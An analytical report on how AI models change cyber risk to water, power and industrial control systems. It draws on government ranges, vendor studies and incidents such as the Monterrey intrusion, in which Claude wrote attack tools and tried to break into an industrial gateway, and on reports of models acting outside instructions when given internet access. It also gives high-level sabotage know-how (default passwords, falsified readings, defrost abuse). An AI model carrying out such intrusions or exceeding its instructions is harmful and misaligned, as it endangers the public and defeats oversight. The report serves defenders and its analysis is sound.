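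Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model had completed a much easier test in fewer than a third of its attempts.

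The attacks were also cheap. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

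The testers misconfigured a router, which made the task easier than they had planned. The models could reach protected internal services from the start without breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security lists other conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. No person or AI responded to the alarms. AISI kept the internet off during every run. In earlier testing, it had deliberately allowed internet access and found that models acted outside their instructions.

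Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided.

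This makes it hard for a water company to assume that its office network is too difficult for an AI agent to take over. A company with nobody watching the alarms at night is in some ways more like the test setup than the well-defended organisation Haigh had in mind. But Zero Energy has no pumps or PLCs, so the test doesn't show what the models could do to such equipment.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

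OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra was unusually dangerous. The company has a set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding which precautions a model needs. For cybersecurity the framework has a "High" threshold and above it a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make a model Critical:

- It can find flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help. The flaws must be "zero-days", meaning that the software's makers do not yet know about them.
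- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the High threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level, and two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards.

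OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

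These results are impressive because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in the world. They also matter to utilities, whose control rooms use ordinary computers as well as specialised equipment. But "Critical" is a judgement about what a model can do to software. It does not mean that OpenAI has shown Astra can cut off a city's power, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds the qualification "with the right tools and access".

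Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in a test suite that uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

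This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra can break into "many well-protected systems". The two companies may mean different things by a hardened target, and they tested different targets. For example, Irregular tested a browser with its main containment feature switched off, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra get past that feature. The results from Zero Energy lend some support to OpenAI's judgement, because the models carried out a whole attack after being given a single goal, but AISI's network was a simulation with nobody monitoring it.

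On Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Astra was hardly any better at avoiding notice, even though it was much better at getting into systems. If the same holds for newer models, a company that watches its network closely still has a good chance of catching one, provided that somebody can respond in time.

### Planning an attack on a utility

Most of these tests concern general computer systems. An October 2026 study by the security company Frenos dealt directly with water and electricity, and reported that AI models develop workable attack plans about 90% of the time. Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models: 13,884 tested individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were runs in a simulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

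Frenos gave each model a description of the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and Frenos checked whether the plan worked in its simulation. This tests whether a model can plan an attack route, which is useful to an attacker, but not whether it could gather the information about the target or carry out the actions.

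The 90% figure applies to only three of the ten models, which scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that three other leading commercial models scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one scored 36.2%, higher than those three, and the best American one scored 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scorers were older, worse at planning or more likely to refuse.

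Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, which could make a real attack fail. An agent might discover its mistake when a command failed and try something else, as the models in Zero Energy did, but the planning score does not measure this. Frenos stressed that the study did not show that AI could choose and attack a target without human direction. Frenos is a security vendor and stands to gain from concern about such attacks, so it would help to have someone else repeat the study.

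Intruders at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to look for a way to the control systems, but investigators found no evidence that they got there, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

### Models that anyone can download

Mythos Preview and the Astra models run on computers that their developers control or supervise, so the developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards are imperfect. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick its models into forbidden hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

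Open-weight models lack most of this protection. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy in private. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the model once its weights are public. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

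AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as a closed model from February 2026, but on the ranges it only matched one from November 2025. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

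In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step office range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, only about three months earlier. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a test of exploiting software flaws, however, leading American models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag behind leading models therefore depends a good deal on the skill, and seems to be longest for developing new attacks on software.

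If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expected comparable models to become available sometime in 2027, Help Net Security reports.

Price is unlikely to hold attackers back. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At the lowest price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $1,200, and would need only a few of them to be badly defended.

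## Reaching the computers that run machinery

An intruder who takes over a water company's office network can read its email and lock its billing server, but the computers that run the pumps are usually on a separate network. To stop the water, the intruder has to get into that network or find a controller that anyone can contact from outside.

### Separate networks and the connections between them

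In a common layout, a small buffer network sits between the office network and the control network that runs the machinery. Firewalls on both sides of the buffer block all traffic that their rules don't allow. The control network sends its readings to a server in the buffer, where office staff can look them up, so no office computer needs to contact a pump controller. Some companies add a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the control network but lets nothing in. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) recommends both the buffer and the gateway. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) recommends that engineers working remotely first log in to a secured computer that controls and monitors the connection.

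The separation between office and control systems is incomplete because managers want live readings and engineers want to fix faults without driving to them. The Bond Buyer reports that the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, told Congress in 2024 that utilities' office and control systems used to operate independently but are increasingly converging.

Outside companies control many of the connections to this machinery. A utility may hire a contractor, called an integrator, to install and remotely maintain its control equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that the owner may then not realise that the equipment is exposed. A break-in at one supplier can also put many customers at risk. Micro-Comm, which supplies American water companies, advised its customers to change their passwords as a precaution after a break-in, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US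 water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. The FBI told Micro-Comm that the attack was opportunistic rather than targeted.

Some controllers are not separated from the internet at all. A cheap way to monitor an unstaffed pumping station or tank is to attach a modem that uses the mobile-phone network. If the modem makes the controller reachable from the internet and nothing in between checks who is connecting, a stranger can contact it as easily as the operator can. The stranger may not have to guess a password, because some owners never change the factory default and lists of default passwords circulate online, as McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

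Small utilities have particular trouble with this. One of the two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin that he was the only door between the Iranians and the town's water. But CISA (2026) warned that attackers were hitting water companies of all sizes. A company with good security at its head office can still have an open controller at a distant pump, and CISA warned that vendors or integrators may have installed unrecorded modems that routine scans miss.

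In April 2026 the security company Censys scanned the internet and found more than 5,200 exposed controllers from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. About three-quarters were on American networks, according to Jacobs in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*, which makes roughly 3,900. Not all of these run anything important, and many have nothing to do with water.

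### The Monterrey intrusion

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI to break into Monterrey's water and drainage utility and 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker entered the utility through its office network. The utility serves one of Mexico's largest metropolitan areas, so it is the sort of target that citywide disruption would require.

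The evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the attacker's own files. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of them in late February and asked Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, to help with the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts that AI had written.

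Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, which meant writing, testing and repairing tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that the attacker collected and turned it into structured Spanish text. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving from one machine to another. Claude also wrote a program for controlling the captured machines remotely, and took it from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos thinks that AI reduced days or weeks of toolmaking to hours. This is an experienced judgement, but nobody timed a human attacker doing the same work.

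In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the machinery and the offices and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had given Claude no information about industrial systems, Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and began looking for a way in.

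A person had broken into the network and ordered the survey, so the model did not decide by itself to attack a waterworks. But Dragos found no sign that this person knew much about industrial equipment or had set out to reach it, so the model supplied both the knowledge and the suggestion. It did this within hours of entering the network, and Dragos says that people working by hand take considerably longer.

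The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of factory passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them in a large automated attempt to log in. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. Dragos does not explain the failure in more detail, but presumably the utility had changed the factory password to one that Claude could not guess from the information it had collected.

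The attacker therefore had extensive access to the office computers but no known access to the machinery, and did not affect the water. If the gateway's password had been weaker, the attacker might have reached its controls, but stopping a city's water supply would have taken further steps.

Dragos found no new industrial technique in the intrusion. Claude quickly combined well-documented methods, and Dragos concluded that the models available at the time gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, which makes this conclusion more believable. But the intrusion ended before Mythos Preview or the Astra models came out, so the conclusion may not hold for them.

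### The Iran-linked campaign against exposed controllers

The attacks of 2026 that did affect American machinery reached it directly over the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) describes a group linked to Iran that has been disrupting controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. The group rented servers abroad and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to badly configured controllers. It did not need to go through an office network first or, as Jacobs reports, to exploit any previously unknown software flaw.

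Once connected, the attackers copied the project files, which contain a controller's program. They changed or deleted parts of the programs and altered what operators saw on their screens. At one American site, the program they loaded kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without operators being warned.

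These attackers gained control over machinery, which the Monterrey attacker never did. The agencies say the activity disrupted operations and cost the victims money "in a few cases", but they do not name the victims or say how long any outage lasted. Their account of the attackers' methods does not mention AI.

Hackers had done something similar before AI agents were very useful. Starting in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. McLaughlin links the same group to the Aliquippa intrusion.

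The agencies published their warning on 7 April 2026 and expanded it on 22 July. Four days later, attackers found many exposed controllers in Minnesota.

### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to WaterTechOnline's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers hit across the country that month. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers were connected directly to mobile modems with no firewall in between.

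The method was crude. The FBI and EPA say the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or command them. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites.

In one of the more serious cases, the pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. The town asked residents to save water while the supply came from a tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, McLaughlin reports. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and ran them by hand. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack also affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Both kept their services going, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

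The worst case was in Clayton County, Georgia, outside Atlanta. Attackers locked operators out and shut down a pumping station, which lowered the water pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

Musheno (2026) collected the publicly known cases for CSIS, an American research institute, in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. The cases total 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota. CSIS graded the Georgia attack medium and all the others low or medium-low, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

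Attackers gained access in more than 100 places, but in most of the known cases little happened to the water. The FBI and EPA attribute this partly to what each controller did. Some only monitored equipment, so losing one kept operators from seeing its readings but didn't stop a pump. The effects also depended heavily on whether staff could switch to manual operation. None of the reported cases reached the threshold for citywide disruption.

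The number of victims is still striking. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. The number also weakens the assumption that separate ownership protects water companies from a repeated attack. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let attackers reuse a method across, for example, all 30 customers of one contractor.

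That might explain why so many victims were in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive, because the state is prominent in this year's American elections. A shared contractor or type of equipment would produce the same cluster even if nobody chose the state, and a statewide investigation may have found more of the victims there.

American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). McLaughlin reported on 12 August that nobody had claimed responsibility, but CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers did. It adds that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate what they have done. Neither the FBI and EPA's notice nor CISA's alert mentions AI, and an attacker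 hardly needs AI to change a password on an open device.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In their August 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in factories, power systems and waterworks. The attackers search the internet for exposed controllers. Their scripts draw on public information about known weaknesses and use freely available software to communicate with the devices. They disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools so security staff are less likely to notice them.

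The agencies believe that this "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to build a working tool. Someone who knew little about Siemens equipment once had to study how it communicates, write code and work out why the code failed. A language model can now do much of that. Dragos saw the same cycle of writing and repairing tools at Monterrey, though those were for office networks.

According to the advisory, attackers have read data from controllers and written to some of them, which the agencies think may be a way of testing their tools or preparing for later sabotage. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies do not say how many controllers were affected or how they recognised the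 scripts as AI-written. Still, five agencies have reported attackers using AI against the controllers themselves, which goes further than anything Dragos found in Monterrey.

### Faster break-ins or new targets

In these cases, AI may only be speeding up break-ins to systems that were already poorly protected. Claude used public techniques in Monterrey, and a reasonable password stopped it. The Siemens scripts exploit known weaknesses in badly protected devices. The Minnesota attackers apparently did not use AI. If AI only speeds up such break-ins, a utility can deal with most of the problem by taking its controllers off the internet and changing its passwords, and AI mainly gives it less time to do so.

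More worryingly, AI may make thousands of small, poorly defended sites worth attacking for the first time. A criminal has little to gain from attacking a town of 1,700 people, and learning how its equipment works might take days. If a model reduces that to an hour, the attack may become worthwhile, or at least quick enough to try. Dragos points out that far more attackers know office networks than know industrial equipment, and that AI can help them get from one to the other. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for WaterISAC, the American water industry's information-sharing body, also concludes that AI is enabling more attackers to target industrial systems.

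There is better evidence that AI enables new attackers than that it leads to attacks on new targets. Iran-linked hackers were already attacking small American water companies in 2023, probably because they cared more about frightening people than making money. The only known intruder whom AI guided towards industrial equipment was inside a large utility. None of these cases shows that anyone attacked a small site only because AI had made it easy.

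AI could matter more for attacks that have to be tailored to each site. Changing a controller's address and password works much the same way everywhere, so the July attackers could repeat it without knowing much about any town's pumps. Rewriting a program so that the machinery leaves its safe limits while still appearing to work requires understanding the particular plant. The Iran-linked group did this at one site, without any reported help from AI. A model that can interpret stolen project files might let a similar group do it at fifty sites. The Siemens attackers are already reading data from controllers to learn about the sites those controllers run, but the agencies have not reported that the attackers use AI for this step.

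AI can do little to make access easier when a controller is already open. In the invented five-step example, AI helped only with entering the office network and crossing to the control equipment. If a controller is exposed and still has its factory password, an attacker can skip the office network and is close to certain to get in, with or without AI. AI can still increase the number of attempts or help with what comes after access. At Braham, a pump stopped after the attacker got in, but the tank had water in it and the crew knew how to run the plant by hand.

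## Turning access into a physical effect

An attacker who takes over a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a waterworks may be able to cut off the operators' readings, stop the pumps or damage the equipment. Residents may never notice the missing readings, but a wrecked pump can leave them without water until a replacement arrives. Stopping the right pump takes more knowledge of the plant than cutting off the readings, and damaging it takes even more.

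### Blinding, stopping and damaging

The attackers who changed passwords in Minnesota in July 2026 did not need to know what each controller did. The pumps usually keep running, but the danger is that something else goes wrong before staff arrive to check them.

Attackers can also show operators false readings. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) compares this with blanking the screens. Blank screens warn the operators, so the attacker has to do any damage quickly. False readings can give the attacker more time, but the readings have to respond believably to whatever the operators do. If an operator starts a second pump and the displayed pressure does not rise, they will probably investigate.

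To stop a process, an attacker has to know which command stops which machine, or send a stop command to everything in reach. Safety systems can make this easier, because they often respond to a fault by shutting the process down. In 2014 a spying program called Havex reportedly accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant, according to Cary and Cebul. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a plant without understanding how it works.

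Causing physical damage is harder because the attacker has to push equipment past its limits and get around whatever normally prevents that. For example, to burst a pipeline, an attacker would need to know how much pressure the pipe can take, which pumps feed that section, how to command them and which safety features would activate. Cary and Cebul report that past attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a network before acting. The makers of Stuxnet, the software discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reportedly rehearsed first on many centrifuges of the same type.

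Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that in 2026 an intruder misused the valves of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them. The replacements did not match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know enough refrigeration engineering to realize that liquid would wreck a compressor.

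### What absorbs a bad command

A controller can refuse a set point outside the normal range, but an attacker who can rewrite its program can remove that limit. A separate safety system is harder to defeat because it has its own sensors. A purely mechanical device has no network connection to attack. Cary and Cebul's example is a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The capacity of the equipment also limits what an attacker can do. A dosing pump that can deliver at most three times the normal dose cannot deliver a hundred times the normal dose, whatever number someone enters on the control screen.

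Stored water gives the staff time to respond. Suppose that a tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and supplies a district that uses 250 cubic metres an hour. If the pumps that fill the tank stop, then

time until empty = stored volume ÷ (outflow − inflow) = 4,000 ÷ (250 − 0) = 16 hours

An attacker would have to keep the pumps off for 40 hours to leave the district dry for a full day, because the tank would take 16 hours to empty. The crew at Braham, the Minnesota town whose pump stopped in July, needed only a couple of hours to restart it by hand. If the district's crew got even one small pump running at 125 cubic metres an hour, the tank would lose only 125 an hour and last 32 hours instead of 16.

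Sixteen hours is a generous figure, though, because tanks are often not full and people use more water in the morning and evening. If the tank is half full and the district is using 400 cubic metres an hour, the water lasts five hours. False readings are particularly dangerous because the reserve can drain before anyone responds. If an attacker freezes the displayed level and nobody notices for 12 hours, a tank that would have lasted 16 hours has four left. The Iran-linked group that attacked American controllers in the spring altered what operators saw on their screens.

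Other services have different reserves. A heated building takes hours to cool, and a closed freezer that has only lost power takes hours to warm. A power grid stores very little electricity compared with what its customers use, so when an attacker opens a circuit breaker, the homes it supplies usually lose power at once. Power companies rely more on restoring the supply quickly than on stored electricity.

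That often means working by hand, which is possible only if the company has kept the staff and equipment for it. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes two attacks in 2025 that crippled the Russian software for tracking animal products. Some meat plants switched to printed certificates and kept working. Others were too automated to switch to manual work and stopped processing for days. A waterworks that lets its last experienced operators go could end up in the same position.

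### The record so far

The table lists some of the best-known attacks on physical services, what the public lost in each, and what is known about any use of AI.

| Attack | Effect on the public | Duration | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers lost power | Up to about six hours | None known |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour by most accounts | None known |
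| Saudi oil and gas plant, 2017 | No public service lost; the plant shut down | Short | None known |
| Lviv, January 2024 | More than 600 blocks of flats lost heating | Almost two days | None reported |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | None; the power stayed on | No outage | Suspected in one program, used on a manufacturer |
| British power plant, July 2026 | None noticeable | Plant offline for four days | Unknown |
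| French food businesses, October 2026 | Food spoiled at about 700 sites | One night, then repairs and restocking | None shown |

None of these attacks reached the threshold for citywide disruption. The 2015 attack in Ukraine came close in the number of people affected but not in duration. The attackers used the operators' control screens to open circuit breakers, and crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. If every customer had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 5.4 million if the same customers had lost power for a whole day.

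Lviv is the other near case, because the outage lasted long enough but affected only part of the city. The attackers tampered with controllers in the district heating system, which then took incorrect measurements and sent cold water to the flats for two days in freezing weather. The attack shows that an outage can last more than a day even if nothing is destroyed.

Language models could not write useful attack code in 2015, 2016 or 2017, so AI almost certainly had no part in those attacks. But the software behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv was already quite automated. According to Cary and Cebul, it searched the power company's network for equipment by itself and guessed the names of devices that its makers had not identified. The attackers could therefore cause a short blackout with incomplete knowledge of the grid, but the software failed when it tried to disable protective features.

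The Saudi attack was probably the most dangerous of the early cases, although it harmed the public least. The attackers targeted the plant's safety system, but an error in their software caused that system to shut the plant down. Cary and Cebul think that without the error, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage.

In Poland, attackers struck wind and solar sites, among others, in a coordinated operation that Ginter and colleagues attribute to Russia. The attackers permanently disabled some of the control equipment, but the sites kept generating electricity. Ginter and colleagues call the attack a near miss. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, suspected that a language model had written part of a data-wiping program from the same campaign. The attackers used that program on a manufacturing company, so it is evidence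 that they used AI in the campaign, but not that they used it to sabotage the energy sites.

Less is known about the British plant, which the energy minister, Michael Shanks, described only as a "small-scale energy generator" (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). Nobody has published how the attackers got in or what they did, so we can't tell whether they used AI. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American water attacks that month (Axios, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026).

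#### How incidents get overstated

When hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, other generators made up the difference and there was no noticeable effect on the supply. The shutdown is easy to mistake for a four-day blackout. Even careful writers can exaggerate the effects of an attack. Cary and Cebul write in their introduction that the 2016 attack plunged Kyiv into darkness for several hours, but later call it a short blackout. In most accounts, it lasted about an hour and affected about a fifth of the city's electricity use.

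The best-known example is Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had got into the water plant's computer system and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide more than a hundredfold. Water companies use small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but large amounts cause burns. An operator saw the setting change and put it back at once. News outlets around the world reported an attempt to poison a city.

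Officials said at the time that the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone and that other monitoring would have caught the change. Two years later, the former city manager called the episode a non-event and said that an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI could not confirm that anyone had broken in. Nobody has suggested that AI was involved. Even if the sheriff was right about the intruder, changing the setting is not enough to poison anyone, because the pump also has to be able to deliver the dose and the plant's monitoring has to miss it.

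#### Counting attacks

Ginter and colleagues try to avoid this problem by counting only deliberate attacks with physical consequences that they can confirm from public sources. They counted 76 in 2024 and 57 in 2025. Ginter works for Waterfall, a company that sells protection for industrial networks, so reporting a falling count goes against his employer's commercial interest.

The decline suggests that AI had not yet caused a large increase in physical attacks by the end of 2025. But most of the attacks counted were ransomware, and many of those affected only office computers but still forced companies to stop production. Attacks by states and political activists, who more often intend physical harm, doubled to 14. At least five of those were connected with the war in Ukraine, and the numbers are too small to show much of a trend. Ginter and colleagues also argue that states use the cheapest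 tool that will do the job and save their better ones, so past attacks understate what states can do.

The 2026 count will be hard to compare with these because the French attack hit about 700 places in one operation, and Ginter and colleagues generally don't count shops.

### Refrigerators in France

French authorities have blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. American agencies regard Shahid Kaveh as the same group as CyberAv3ngers, which they have linked to attacks on American water companies (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The French report lists at least 15 fires. Iran denied involvement (UA.News, *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*).

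Not everyone accepts the French account. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the attack, and Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect any state. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) concludes that no one has independently confirmed either the French attribution or the groups' claim.

The uncertainty is partly because the attack was so easy. Refrigerators have a defrost function that warms the coils to melt ice, and the attackers made it run for hours. DomainTools Investigations found that the controllers were open to the internet and used default passwords, so anyone who found them could have carried out the attack. A French security engineer said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

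Amir Preminger of the security company Claroty did not think the supermarket attack was sophisticated, but he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that nobody starts a defrost by typing the wrong number. The attackers had to choose the defrost function, so they needed a little knowledge of refrigeration. That knowledge was so valuable because it worked in hundreds of shops.

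A technician at one shop saw several settings change every second, which suggests that the attackers had automated the changes. An ordinary script can do that, and there is no public evidence that they used AI.

The shops lost so much food because nobody was there at night to notice. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* reports that the losses could reach tens of millions of euros. In early November, a second wave of attacks hit refrigeration systems in about a dozen European countries. On the same night, attackers set cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service to 110°C. According to DomainTools Investigations, separate monitoring prevented the loss of the stored products, and Sekoia reports that staff stepped in. The attack was much the same as in the shops, but the blood service kept its stocks because it had a warning that did not depend on the controllers and someone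 to act on it.

The October attackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described the effects there as moderate, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

### Tests on industrial equipment

Few real attacks have involved both AI and machinery, so experiments are the best available evidence of what AI could add. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported a trial on a real controller. Its researchers had earlier developed an attack that let them run their own code on one model of PLC without a password. In the trial, they asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar model from the same manufacturer, and gave Claude the original attack, a copy of the new controller's software and access to the device itself.

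Claude succeeded, but with a lot of help. The researchers had to get it out of dead ends, correct false leads and supply technical context, and they switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6 partway through. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes.

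The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. While testing its ideas, Claude overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory and disabled the device for good.

That mistake would end an attempt to operate a plant secretly for weeks. But it might satisfy an attacker who only wants the pump to stop, and the water company would have to replace the controller instead of restarting it. The attackers in Poland deliberately disabled equipment this way. So an agent's unreliability protects a plant less well against crude sabotage than against precise sabotage.

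Forescout's controller was not running anything, so the trial did not test whether Claude understood an industrial process. The trial also used models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones would probably need less help. Forescout had previously shown that a flaw of this type could let an attacker override the safety system of a movable bridge, but doing so took considerable expertise. The worry is that AI will make such specialised work easy enough to repeat on many devices.

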